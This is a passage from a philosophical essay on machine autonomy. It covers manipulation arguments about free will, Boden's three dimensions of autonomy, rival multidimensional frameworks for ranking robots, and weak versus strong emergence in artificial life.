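- Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, and this leads him to the decision.
- Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- Plum had an ordinary upbringing, but in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

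The cases start with obvious manipulation and reduce it step by step. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains that the mechanism behind Plum's decision meets the compatibilists' conditions in every case. For example, he is not in a frenzy, and he does not disown his desire to kill. Pereboom claims that Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists press the button, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. If so, nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

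In Mele's zygote argument, the manipulator acts only at the agent's creation. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its complete present state, so she can assemble a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up normally, reasons well and controls himself admirably, and thirty years later he judges it best to do what Diana planned. If Ernie is not responsible for this, it is hard to say why someone in the same universe whose zygote nobody designed would be responsible for their actions. An engineer who installs a machine's values resembles Diana but has far less foresight.

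Cardoso and Pereira could agree with Pereboom that nobody deserves blame and still hold that some agents act on their own reasons. His conclusion concerns responsibility, and they have already separated autonomy from the kind of control that responsibility is supposed to need. But this defence does not fully answer his argument, because a critic can use the same cases to ask whether Plum's reasons are his own. When the neuroscientists press the button, many people will feel that Plum's reasons are not his own.

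One reply is that autonomy depends partly on how an agent acquired its values. Mele supports this with a story about two philosophers. Ann works long hours because, over many years, she has come to care about her work more than anything else. Beth prefers a more varied life until her dean hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values overnight. The two women now want the same things and endorse them equally, but Beth's hard work seems less her own. According to Mele, this is because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life.

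Under this condition, too, reprogramming a working machine can damage its autonomy in a way that programming a new one cannot, because a new machine has no such capacities to bypass. But Diana bypassed nothing in Ernie either, so someone who thinks that Ernie lacks autonomy has to require more. They might require that an agent take part in forming its own values, but they must then say how large a part is enough, since no agent can choose the values with which it makes its first choice.

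In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that direct manipulation changes the causal process it enters, so that the process no longer counts as an exercise of intentional agency at all. This offers a way to isolate the case of the button. A comparable case for machines would be an operator who secretly alters the route scores while the robot's planner is comparing them. The argument helps less with values that a designer installed years before the decision.

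The opposite reply is that only an agent's present structure matters. Frankfurt held that if manipulators give a man a whole new character, and he identifies with the desires that now move him, he is responsible for acting on them. On this view, Beth is as autonomous on the morning after her brainwashing as Ann is, and a machine could be autonomous on the day it leaves the factory. Defenders of the view can also argue through Pereboom's cases in reverse. If Plum acts on his own reasons in the case where he has an ordinary upbringing, and no step between the cases makes a relevant difference, then he also acts on his own reasons in the case where neuroscientists press the button.

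However, a designer can give an agent both a desire and approval of that desire. Suppose a company builds a shopping assistant that wants to recommend the company's products and, on reflection, approves of wanting to. Its attitudes are perfectly consistent because the company made them so. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, contrasts views that look only at structure or procedure with "normative-capacity" accounts, on which autonomy partly consists in the ability to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to one's choices. On such an account, it matters how the assistant responds when it learns that one of the products has injured people. If no evidence could change its approval, its reflection makes no real difference, but if some could, the company's original motive matters much less.

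For the concept that Cardoso and Pereira need, this ability to revise seems more important than how an agent first acquired its values. A woman who grew up in a strict sect had no say in her first values, but as an adult she can examine them and make them her own or reject them. History still matters as evidence, since brainwashing tends to damage the abilities this examination requires. Pereboom's claim about blame may be correct even if the woman is autonomous.

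### Rival proposals

Nomy Arpaly would leave autonomy out of the theory of moral worth and use praiseworthiness and blameworthiness instead. Cardoso and Pereira report her finding that people use the word "autonomy" for "at least eight distinct things". For example, a man who needs help to wash and dress but lets nobody tell him how to vote is autonomous in one sense and not in another. Cardoso and Pereira take her count as a warning and decline to clear up the ambiguity. They also describe their own formulation as similar to hers, which is odd, since she thinks the theory can do without the concept. The warning applies to them too, because they begin by treating autonomy as acting on reasons one takes as one's own and end by treating it as a cycle that a thermostat might run. Still, ambiguity is often a reason to define a word rather than abandon it. Praise and blame would also be an awkward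 starting point for machines, because people disagree about whether anyone can sensibly blame a machine.

Fabio Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, argues that talk of autonomy needlessly complicates debates about machines as moral agents. He objects to engineers' use of the word because development alternates between "getting ready", when people prepare a system, and "running", when it operates. If the system hits an error while running, people take it back and fix it. Tollon concludes that the system's intelligence is a joint achievement of people and machine, and that "autonomous" does not describe the system at the level of design. But the same reasoning seems to deny autonomy to a trainee pilot who can fly solo, since she also returned to the simulator with her instructor after mistakes, and her skill is also a joint achievement.

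His objection to the moral use of the word, which is directed at the philosopher Deborah Johnson, is more persuasive. Johnson reserves true autonomy for human beings because she thinks their choices are free and not determined. If she is right, nobody can say which beings are autonomous without first settling the free will debate. Tollon recommends keeping autonomy apart from responsibility, and gives the example of a drone that flies itself to a location someone entered by mistake and kills civilians there. The drone was autonomous in a weak sense, but the blame lies with human error. These points count against Johnson's definition more than against the word. Tollon allows that there are less burdensome definitions, such as the ability to act in accordance with one's aims, and leaves it to others to develop one, which Cardoso and Pereira's chapter had already tried to do.

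Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, keep the word "autonomy" and give it a Kantian meaning. They define autonomous action as behaviour that can be explained both by its causes and by the agent's reasons. A hiccup has only causes, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both causes in the brain and a reason. Both explanations can be true at once, so autonomy is compatible with determinism. If this is right, Kantian autonomy does not require freedom from causation, and Cardoso and Pereira gave up on that tradition too quickly.

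Hooker and Kim use this definition to argue that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical. An agent's reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent, so no autonomous action is unethical. The most important of these principles is a version of Kant's test for maxims, which requires that an agent be able to believe rationally that its reasons would still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way.

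They apply the principle to a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren for non-emergency patients to save time. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would start to ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. The designer cannot get around the principle by writing a separate instruction for each route and hour, each too specific to affect other drivers, because the real reason behind all of them is still to save time. The principle allows some deception. Employees in Amsterdam lied to the Nazi police about where Anne Frank's family was hiding, and their lie would have kept the secret even if everyone with the same reason had lied and the police had believed nobody.

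To be autonomous in this sense, a machine would have to produce reasons for its actions, find the general policy behind its specific instructions, and work out what would happen if everyone followed that policy. Hooker and Kim regard a neural network's output as a cause of a robot's behaviour rather than a reason for it, so that output would not be enough. They call building such a machine "an extremely daunting challenge".

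Hooker and Kim's argument depends on the claim that incoherent reasons explain nothing, which is hard to believe. A burglar's wish for money explains why he broke a window, whether or not he could accept a world in which everyone steals. Hooker and Kim have to say that the burglary was not an exercise of agency, which makes it unclear how anyone can blame him for it. Henry Sidgwick made a similar objection to Kant in the nineteenth century. White's *Autonomous Reboot* discusses a related challenge from Ryan Tonkens, that a machine that was autonomous in Kant's sense would have to be free to act immorally sometimes, whereas the people who build ethical machines want them to be perfectly reliable.

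The definition would not make anyone safer by itself, either. An ambulance that misuses its siren is not truly autonomous by this standard, but it can still endanger people on the road. Hooker and Kim accept that they are offering a better concept rather than an engineering solution, and they want policies and standards to ensure that machines independent of human control are also autonomous in their sense. Their test also gives only a yes or no for each action, so a child who partly understands why she should not lie gets no credit for that understanding. Cardoso and Pereira turned to Boden's three dimensions partly to give credit in such cases.

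## The dimensions of autonomy

Calling a child "partly autonomous" is not very informative unless we know in which respects she is autonomous. In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, Boden (1993) identified three such respects to solve a puzzle about control, and Cardoso and Pereira use the same three.

### Boden's puzzle

An agent seems less autonomous when its surroundings drive its behaviour. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, explained the erratic path of an ant as a series of simple, immediate reactions to the ground it was crossing. He thought environmental cues also trigger much of people's skilled behaviour, including chess and typing. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that the environment, not "autonomous man", is in control, which would mean people deserve no credit for what they achieve.

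But following an internal plan seems to reduce autonomy too. Early AI robots operated in rooms with flat floors and plain shapes, and planned their movements in advance. An unexpected obstacle could stop them or leave them repeating a useless action. Researchers in "situated robotics" later built machines with no such plan, whose bodies and circuits suited them to a particular environment. They called these machines autonomous and considered a robot that obeys a preset program a mere puppet.

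The grocery robot seems to lack autonomy either way. The street determines its path if it reacts to each kerb as it comes, and its engineers determine it if the robot follows a stored route whatever happens.

Boden's solution is that autonomy "is not an all-or-nothing property". She distinguishes three dimensions of the way a system's behaviour is controlled, which she numbers but which are easier to follow with names:

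- **Inner history** is the extent to which a system responds to its surroundings indirectly, through inner mechanisms that depend partly on its own past. A direct response depends only on how the surroundings are now.
- **Self-generation** is the extent to which the system's controlling mechanisms come from the system itself and not from outside.
- **Reflective revision** is the extent to which the system can reflect on those mechanisms or selectively change them, to suit its general interests or the problem in front of it.

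The two complaints about control concern different dimensions. An ant that reacts to each pebble is low on inner history. A robot that follows an engineer's plan is low on self-generation, and also on reflective revision if it cannot change the plan when a road is closed. Neither complaint is an objection to responding to the world or having a plan. A woman who plans a walking holiday around what she learned on the last one, and changes her route when she finds a bridge down, does both and is high on all three dimensions. Boden adds that an autonomous individual's behaviour is "nicely responsive to the specific problem-situation", so a system does not become more autonomous by ignoring its surroundings, as a music box does.

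### What each dimension measures

The grocery robot's bumper switch is very low on inner history because it cuts the power whenever something touches the bumper, no matter how often that has happened before. A dog that refuses to walk down one street because a car once hit it there is much higher, and its littermate may trot down that street happily. According to Boden, the more a creature's past differs from that of others, the more individual its behaviour will appear. She requires only that past experience changes the response, not that the dog explicitly represents the car or its own goals. Philosophers and students of animal behaviour disagree about whether dogs have such representations.

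Self-generation is distinct from being shaped by experience. Here Boden contrasts behaviour that arises from self-organising processes with behaviour that a designer deliberately prefigured. Suppose engineers give the grocery robot a table with a blank space for each customer's preferred doorstep. After a year of deliveries the table is full, and the robot behaves differently from every other robot of its model. Its behaviour now depends heavily on its past, but it is still low on self-generation because the engineers planned for exactly this kind of learning.

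Boden illustrates self-organisation with a flock of birds, which divides around a tall building and re-forms on the far side, although no bird has any notion of the flock. Computer simulations produce flocking from a few simple rules for each bird, none of which refers to a flock. The evolved robots that she discusses earlier in the paper seem to be examples of self-organisation in a single machine. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands simulated insect-like robots, each with a small neural network connecting its sensors to its motors. An evolutionary procedure repeatedly varied the designs and kept the more successful ones, so the networks gradually adapted to a task, sometimes in surprising ways. The robots had whiskers as well as eyes, but if the task did not require whiskers, the network could lose its links to them and the eyes could take over the spare units. If one eye was enough, the other could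 lose its links too. The researchers also built physical robots. Perhaps every 100 or 1,000 generations, they adjusted the hardware to match the current simulated design and used the real robot's successes and failures to guide further evolution.

A robot like this can be high on self-generation but low on inner history. Its ancestors' history shaped its network, but if the network retains nothing from one moment to the next, the robot reacts only to what its eye registers now, as directly as Simon's ant does.

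Calling such a network "self-generated" is generous, because the evolutionary procedure produced it before this particular robot existed. The robot qualifies only because Boden contrasts self-generation with deliberate design. Being unexpected cannot be enough, or every programming error would make a machine more autonomous. The evolved network differs from an error in that a process of adaptation fitted it to the robot's task, although the researchers chose that task and the standard of success.

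The smoker who stops keeping cigarettes in the house ranks high on reflective revision, since he examines one of his own desires and acts to weaken it. A cuckoo clock ranks as low as possible. Boden's wording covers both systems that reflect on their mechanisms and systems that only modify them, which makes evolutionary programs hard to place. They modify their own rules, and Boden allows that something broadly similar may happen in human minds. But their variation and selection imitate biological evolution rather than conscious deliberation, which many people regard as the core of human autonomy.

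Boden accepts that popular view only for the sake of argument. She mentions evidence from psychology that conscious thoughts matter less than people like to think, and points out that people often treat unthinking spontaneity as a sign of freedom. If conscious deliberation does matter, she finds the old planning programs more helpful than artificial insects. She takes consciousness to involve reflecting at one level on processes at a lower level, and the planning programs solved problems at several levels. Those programs followed methods that people had written for them, however, and the researchers who had gone furthest with self-generation had little to offer on reflection.

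### A slope with no people at the top

Cardoso and Pereira picture Boden's dimensions as a mountain. Objects and artefacts with no autonomy lie at the bottom. Some self-organising and self-replicating processes blur the line where the ascent begins, and above them animals, people and artificial agents move up and down the slope as their capacities change. Human beings fall short of the summit because they are not purely rational and their decisions depend on their circumstances. Only imaginary or supernatural beings could live there, but Cardoso and Pereira keep it as an ideal by which to orient the rest. They leave it to others to decide where on the slope "real" autonomy begins.

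In the mountain image, people lose the privileged position Kant gave them, and a person can become less autonomous when drunk and recover by morning. But the image also suggests that every being has a single altitude, which three separate dimensions do not provide. Earlier in the chapter, Cardoso and Pereira compare their scheme to a map, which fits the dimensions better because one town can be further north than another without being further east.

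Cardoso and Pereira also change the meaning of the dimensions by relabelling them. Inner history becomes "responsiveness to the environment", but an ant that reacts to every pebble is highly responsive, and Boden placed it low on inner history. Reflective revision becomes openness to self-modification, or "evolution", which requires no reflection. Since they took the capacity for reflection from Dworkin and wanted to keep it, Boden's wording suits their purpose better than their own.

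They suggest a possible fourth dimension, an agent's aptitude for producing its own reasons to explain or justify what it does. This would give autonomy a social side, and few animals other than humans would score well on it. The grocery robot might explain a left turn by reporting that the right turn had a higher cost. To justify the turn, it would have to give a reason in favour of it, such as the danger to pedestrians on the other street.

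The ability to explain oneself is different from reflective revision. Someone may think hard about her values and change them without being able to explain herself to anybody, and a program could produce a fluent justification without consulting whatever process selected its action. Cardoso and Pereira remark that agents' reasons sometimes look like an afterthought. A high score on the fourth dimension should therefore require that the agent acted on the reasons it gives, which is much harder to establish than whether those reasons sound sensible.

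### Comparing three machines

An autonomy profile lists a system's standing on each dimension separately. Consider an ordinary thermostat, a robot with an evolved controller, and the robot knight from Cardoso and Pereira's second computer model, which adopts new moral rules when a princess tells it to. Suppose also that the evolved robot's network retains some activity from one moment to the next. Rough profiles for the three might look like this:

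| System | Inner history | Self-generation | Reflective revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Low | Low | Low |
| Evolved robot | Medium | High | Low |
| Robot knight | Medium | Low | Medium |

The thermostat responds to the present temperature according to a setting that someone else chose and a mechanism that its manufacturer designed. The evolved robot scores high on self-generation because nobody wrote its network, but it can't examine or change that network. The evolutionary procedure did the revising, so the whole breeding program would score higher on revision if it were treated as the system. The knight's behaviour depends on what the princess has told it before. It scores low on self-generation because its programmers wrote its original rules and the princess supplies the new ones. Its score for revision is medium because a new rule can override an old one and so change what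 the knight is willing to do, but the knight doesn't evaluate whether the princess's rules are good.

One system is clearly more autonomous than another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses this condition to compare agents, and it can be applied to autonomy in the same way. If *h*, *s* and *r* stand for a system's levels of inner history, self-generation and reflective revision, then system A ranks above system B only if

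*h*(A) ≥ *h*(B), *s*(A) ≥ *s*(B) and *r*(A) ≥ *r*(B),

with at least one of the three strictly greater. Both robots rank above the thermostat. But the evolved robot is higher than the knight on self-generation and lower on reflective revision, so neither ranks above the other. This does not mean that they are equally autonomous. If they were, a small improvement to the knight's capacity for revision would put it ahead, but it would still be lower on self-generation.

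Such cases are common. Three levels on each of three dimensions give 27 possible profiles and 351 pairs of them. The condition ranks 189 of these pairs and leaves 162, or 46 per cent, unranked. Adding Cardoso and Pereira's fourth dimension, also with three levels, raises the unranked share to 62.5 per cent. Real systems are probably not spread evenly across the possible profiles, but an extra dimension can never settle a comparison in which each system is already ahead on at least one dimension.

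Adding up scores would produce a complete ranking, but it would hide a choice about how much each dimension counts. Suppose low counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2. The evolved robot then scores 3 and the knight 2. If reflective revision counts double, they tie at 3, and if it counts triple, the knight wins by 4 to 3. Nothing about the two robots determines how much revision should count. This scoring also requires the assumption that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from medium to high, and the levels are too rough to justify it.

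### "More autonomous" and the single threshold

The claim that one machine is "more autonomous" than another can therefore be ambiguous. Dung describes two ways to understand the equivalent claim about agency. The speaker may mean a single dimension, which they should name, or they may mean that the first machine is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. An advertisement for a "more autonomous" delivery robot is true in the first sense if the new model relies less on its designers' rules, even if it is worse than the old one at revising its behaviour when something goes wrong.

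A single threshold for autonomy has a similar problem. Requiring at least medium on every dimension would exclude both the evolved robot and the knight. Requiring at least medium on two of the three would admit both, and requiring it only on reflective revision would admit only the knight. The profiles give no reason to prefer one of these rules, but the purpose of the threshold might. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can respond to criticism should care about revision, while someone who wants to know how far its designers could foresee its behaviour should care more about self-generation.

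The United States military had this problem in practice when it tried to plan technology around "levels of autonomy". Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, report that a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, unanimously recommended abandoning the debate over how to define such levels. The task force pointed out that a mission consists of many changing functions, some of them simultaneous, and that people and computers may share each one differently. Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels "aren't consistently ordinal", because it is not always clear which of two actions belongs higher on the scale. They accept some comparisons between machines but deny that a single scale can rank them all.

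### Other sets of dimensions

Bradshaw and colleagues propose two dimensions. Self-sufficiency is a machine's capability to take care of itself, as when French speakers call someone who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an "autonomous region". Early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They were capable of a good deal of autonomous action, but failure would have been so expensive that NASA had a large team of engineers manage them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite, letting a machine act freely in situations beyond its competence, over-trust.

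These dimensions can reverse a ranking based on Boden's. Bradshaw and colleagues credit a thermostat with "an admirable degree" of both self-sufficiency and self-directedness within its limited task, although it ranks at the bottom on all three of Boden's dimensions. Boden's dimensions concern where a system's control comes from and whether the system can change it, whereas Bradshaw and colleagues ask whether a machine can do a job and whether people let it. Their ratings therefore depend heavily on the setting. The same thermostat would be much less self-sufficient as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

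It is also unclear which of their two dimensions covers the origin of a machine's goals. Bradshaw and colleagues associate self-sufficiency with the view that autonomous machines generate their own goals. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, adopt the same two dimensions but place the self-generation of goals under self-directedness. Their experiments varied self-directedness using stories in which the user chooses both the goal and the means, the user chooses the goal and the AI chooses the means, or the AI chooses both. Their placement seems more natural, because a machine can set its own goals and be very bad at achieving them.

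The three dimensions in Porter's thesis also describe a machine's relation to people. They are independence from human intervention, from continuous oversight and from explicit instruction. Porter applies them to a self-driving car taking its owner to the supermarket and to a robot that helps care home residents stand up. Both machines are high on independence from intervention. The car is moderately independent of oversight, because its owner is aware of the road but barely monitors the driving, while the care robot is low because a carer is watching it. Porter rates the car "relatively high" on independence from instruction because it relies on neural networks, though it no longer learns on the road. The care robot is higher still, because it learned through trial and error and adapts to its users. Since the car is more independent of oversight but less independent of instruction, these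 two machines cannot be ranked overall either.

If the carer left the room, the care robot would count as more autonomous on the oversight dimension, but its ratings on Boden's dimensions would not change. This fits Porter's view that the autonomy of present machines is "purely negative", meaning that it is the absence of human control and not an ability to set their own aims. The two lists are closest on independence from explicit instruction, which resembles self-generation because both are higher when engineers let a system find its own way of doing something.

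Dung treats autonomy as only one of five dimensions of agency:

- goal-directedness, or seeking out certain states and maintaining them despite disturbances;
- autonomy, or functioning without intentional intervention from outside;
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help;
- planning, or making decisions that depend on one another over a long period;
- intentionality, or acting for reasons.

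A television has no autonomy in this sense because it does nothing until somebody switches it on, whereas an animal starts moving by itself. A system is highly autonomous if it also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and can acquire goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. Dung's example is a cat, which gains new preferences over its life. This combines inner history and self-generation, but the example of the robot with the table of doorsteps shows that they are different. Reflective revision belongs under intentionality, since Dung suggests that acting for reasons may require a system to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

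Dung could therefore consider a machine highly autonomous and Boden consider it much less so, even if they agreed on how it works. Carro and Lagnado also treat autonomy as one component of agency, and their experiments hold the others, such as efficacy and the complexity of goals, constant. Boden, Porter, and Bradshaw and colleagues divide autonomy itself into dimensions. All of them agree that autonomy comes in degrees, but none offers a single scale.

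### Whether the list is arbitrary

A critic may ask why autonomy should have Boden's three dimensions rather than more. Boden calls her three aspects of control "crucial" but does not argue that there are no others, and Cardoso and Pereira easily added a fourth. The choice of dimensions also affects the results, since the thermostat scores well on Bradshaw's two dimensions.

Dung faces the same question about his five dimensions of agency and answers that a list must be justified by its usefulness, including how much it helps to explain. A useful account should, for example, be precise enough to investigate empirically, leave open whether machines can be agents, and stay reasonably close to established usage. Dung takes no position on whether usefulness is evidence that the list captures the real nature of agency or is simply what people want from a list.

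Boden's dimensions do fairly well by this standard, because each one marks a difference that the other two do not. Without inner history, a robot that remembers a dangerous crossing would get the same profile as one that has no memory of it each day. Without self-generation, an evolved controller would get the same profile as an exact copy that an engineer wrote by hand. Without reflective revision, the smoker who works on his craving would get the same profile as one who has never thought about it.

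The example of the copied controller also gives a reason for doubt. The two robots would behave identically in every situation, so a safety inspector would have no reason to distinguish them, but a historian of the technology might. How useful a list is depends on its purpose, and Dung's answer does not show that one list is best for every purpose. It is a good answer to the charge that the list is arbitrary, but it also means that any claim about a system's autonomy profile should state which list it uses.

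### Whether autonomy is one property

If systems can be high on one dimension and low on another, autonomy may not be a single property. Nomy Arpaly's count of at least eight things that people call "autonomy" also suggests this, as does research on artificial life. Froese and colleagues distinguish behavioural autonomy, which concerns self-directed conduct, from constitutive autonomy, which belongs to systems that produce and maintain themselves, as organisms do. They observe that researchers tend to play down the difference between artificial and biological agents when studying behaviour, and to treat it as absolute when studying constitution. In *Autonomy: What is it?* (2008), which introduces a collection of papers on the subject, Boden warned readers not to expect all the clarifications to be equivalent, or even consistent.

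A word can cover several dimensions without being ambiguous. Physical fitness includes strength, endurance and flexibility, and it may be impossible to rank a weightlifter against a marathon runner, but "fitness" is not ambiguous in the way "bank" is. Its components belong together because they all contribute to what a body can do. Anyone who defends "autonomy" in the same way has to explain what its dimensions have in common.

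*Embodied cognition and circular causality* suggests self-determination as a dimension of autonomy. It defines autonomy as the degree to which the environment does not determine a system's behaviour "and, thus," the degree to which the system determines its own goals. The second part does not follow from the first, because a robot that picks its movements at random is not determined by its environment but has no goals to determine. There is also no agreed way to measure autonomy. According to *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, a rigorous, quantifiable definition "remains elusive".

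A better candidate for what unites Boden's dimensions is a system's control over itself. On this view, each dimension limits a different source of control over the same behaviour. Inner history limits control by the system's present surroundings, self-generation limits control by its maker, and reflective revision limits control by mechanisms it already has, including those it acquired through its own past.

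This defence does not cover everything people call autonomy. It leaves out self-sufficiency, which is a form of competence, because a machine can be very competent at carrying out someone else's orders. Constitutive autonomy does not fit easily either, because a bacterium that maintains itself may have no capacity to reflect on anything. So the critic is right that the word covers several properties, but Boden's three dimensions are related.

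Boden's dimensions are not equally important to acting on one's own reasons. That requires a system to represent the goals behind its actions and be able to revise them, and only reflective revision comes close to this ability. The evolved robot may owe very little to its designers' instructions, but if it cannot represent or reconsider what it is doing, scoring high on self-generation does not give it reasons of its own. The knight can at least change its rules, but it depends on the princess to tell it when to change them and to what.

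## What it means to call autonomy emergent

Cardoso and Pereira call autonomy an emergent property, meaning that a whole has it but its parts do not. Philosophers have used "emergent" for both modest and very ambitious claims. Only a modest claim fits Cardoso and Pereira's project, and such a claim does not by itself explain what makes a system's behaviour its own.

### Strong and weak emergence

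Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, quotes one of the earliest precise definitions, which the British philosopher C. D. Broad published in 1925. Broad considers a whole in which parts A, B and C stand in a relation R. A property of this whole is emergent in his sense if:

1. all wholes with the same kinds of parts in the same kind of relation have it;
2. the parts can also occur in wholes where they stand in a different relation;
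3. nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation and in those other wholes.

A mechanist, who thinks the parts explain everything about the whole, rejects only the last condition. In the 1920s an emergentist could point to water, whose properties chemists could not deduce from those of hydrogen and oxygen. Quantum mechanics later explained much of chemistry, which is one reason emergentism lost influence in the 1930s.

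Philosophers now call a property of a system strongly emergent if nobody could derive it, even in principle, from the system's parts and their interactions. Many add that such a property has causal powers beyond the combined powers of the parts. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, concedes that these powers are logically possible but finds them "uncomfortably like magic". He also noticed that philosophers looking for scientific examples kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them then about twenty-five years old.

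Bedau defines weak emergence for systems whose parts change state according to fixed rules. A property of such a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules, the starting state and any outside influences, but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step.

Bedau illustrates weak emergence with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off small patterns that travel across the grid. The rules determine whether it will grow forever, but the only known way to find out is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau insists that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to go through the steps to find a weakly emergent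 property, so the need for simulation does not come from human ignorance.

Many properties of wholes are easier to derive. No single point is round, but if all the points of a figure lie at the same distance from a centre, we can deduce that the figure is a circle. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls roundness emergent only in a "nominal" sense, because it is the kind of property that a whole can have and its parts cannot.

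### The simulated flock

The best-known example of emergence in artificial life is a program that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. It moves a collection of simple units, called Boids, according to three rules that Boden lists:

1. Keep a minimum distance from other objects, including other Boids.
2. Match the average velocity of the Boids nearby.
3. Move towards the perceived centre of mass of the Boids nearby.

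None of the rules mentions a flock, yet the Boids stay together when they turn, stragglers rejoin them, and the group re-forms after passing an obstacle. Suppose a programmer puts a pillar in their path and wants to know how many will pass on the left. Each Boid responds to its neighbours, which are responding to theirs, so a small change in the starting positions may change the answer. She can derive the answer from the rules and the starting positions, so the flock's behaviour is not strongly emergent. But as far as anyone knows, she can do this only by running the program, so the behaviour is weakly emergent.

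The program shows that rules about close neighbours are enough to produce a flock without a leader or a plan. It does not establish that real birds follow these rules.

Boden distinguishes emergence that people can explain and understand from emergence that they can explain but not understand. Flocking is intelligible because anyone who knows the three rules can see why flocks form, even if they can't predict where a particular flock will be in a minute. Her example of unintelligible emergence is a graphics program by Karl Sims. It begins with a random image and makes nineteen variations by changing the short piece of code that generated it. A person picks one image to vary again, or two to "mate", and the process repeats with each new generation. Sims could read the code behind any image and its parents, but he often could not say why that code produced that image. If the program had made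 only one change per generation, he could have worked it out.

This distinction depends on what observers can understand, but autonomy should not. A robot would not become less autonomous if its engineers came to understand its neural network.

Boden also connects emergence with autonomy through perception, since creatures may come to perceive and respond to a pattern once it has emerged. If Boids could recognise whole flocks and preferred to join large ones, for example, flocks would gain and lose members in ways that the original rules do not produce. Boden thinks that behaviour becomes more autonomous as such levels of pattern and response build up, because the surroundings then influence it less directly. This gain comes from the creature's ability to perceive and use the pattern, so a Boid does not become more autonomous merely by being part of a flock.

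### What Cardoso and Pereira think emerges

According to Cardoso and Pereira, what emerges as autonomy is "something like a form, or pattern, or function" rather than a thing. They use the word "emergence" for cases where the relations between parts determine what the whole is like more than the parts' own properties do.

They interpret this through functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays in a system, not because of what it is made of. A functionalist might say that pain is whatever state is normally caused by injury and normally makes a creature wince and avoid the source. A creature with a very different chemistry could then be in pain. If autonomy is a role or pattern of this kind, a logic program, like a brain, could in principle have it.

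Cardoso and Pereira describe emergence broadly enough to include roundness, which depends entirely on how points are related. Functionalism does not narrow the description much, because a pocket calculator also, unsurprisingly, performs its function because of how its parts are connected. Taken literally, their claim is therefore only one of nominal emergence.

Strong emergence would defeat their purpose, which was to rid autonomy of the appearance of magic. They offer computer programs as examples of autonomy. Anyone with the code, the inputs and enough time can derive what a program does, so if autonomy were strongly emergent, no program could have it just by running.

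Weak emergence fits some of the examples, such as the simulated populations in which cooperation evolves. It fits the robot knight less well, because once the princess has forbidden him to kill the human guard, a reader can work out on paper that the only way to reach her is past the giant spider.

Autonomy does not seem to require weak emergence. Suppose a judge has thought carefully about bribery and always refuses bribes. Her friends can predict her next refusal without simulating her brain, but this doesn't make her less autonomous. Similarly, if a mathematician found a formula for predicting the grocery robot's choices that didn't require running its software, nothing about the robot would change.

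Emergence does not imply degrees, so calling autonomy emergent means something different from saying that it comes in degrees and that nobody specified it in advance. For example, a thin layer of liquid heated from below passes into a new state in which rolling currents, called convection cells, appear.

Calling autonomy emergent adds a claim about where it comes from. If Cardoso and Pereira are right, no single component contains autonomy, and it depends on how the components interact with each other and their surroundings. It should then be possible to change a robot's autonomy by rearranging its parts, but replacing every part with a different one that does the same job should not change it.

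In *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) discuss a simulated agent that could issue instructions to itself. They conclude from it that modelling autonomy as a function is fragile, because autonomy is a property of a system's whole organisation. "Pattern" is therefore a safer word than "function", which can suggest a module that engineers add to an otherwise finished machine.

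### Systems that maintain themselves

For Di Paolo and Iizuka, an autonomous organisation must also keep itself in existence. Froese and colleagues call this constitutive autonomy and trace it to the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing its own components and keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, as a living cell does. Behavioural autonomy requires only stable or flexible interaction with an environment, and a designer may have decided what the system is and what counts as success.

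Froese and colleagues argue that behavioural autonomy is so easy to achieve that the term risks becoming meaningless, and some writers even call a remotely controlled Mars explorer "autonomous". They consider constitutive autonomy more precisely defined, but it excludes almost every artificial agent. Researchers also disagree about whether constitutive autonomy comes in degrees. Varela held that a system is either autopoietic or not, which does not fit Cardoso and Pereira's account of autonomy as a gradual slope. The philosopher Mark Bickhard instead considers how actively a system contributes to its own persistence, which can vary. Froese and colleagues treat behavioural and constitutive autonomy as two dimensions, so a robot can improve greatly on one and hardly at all on the other.

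Barandiaran explains how constitutive autonomy could arise from chemistry. He distinguishes structural emergence, in which many interacting units form a law-like pattern, from organisational emergence, in which different parts do different jobs that together maintain the whole. Crystals, traffic jams and flocks are structural, so on his view these standard examples of emergence are the wrong kind for explaining autonomy. Convection cells are a little closer to organisational emergence because their currents help to sustain themselves, but the cells vanish when the heating stops and cannot prevent this.

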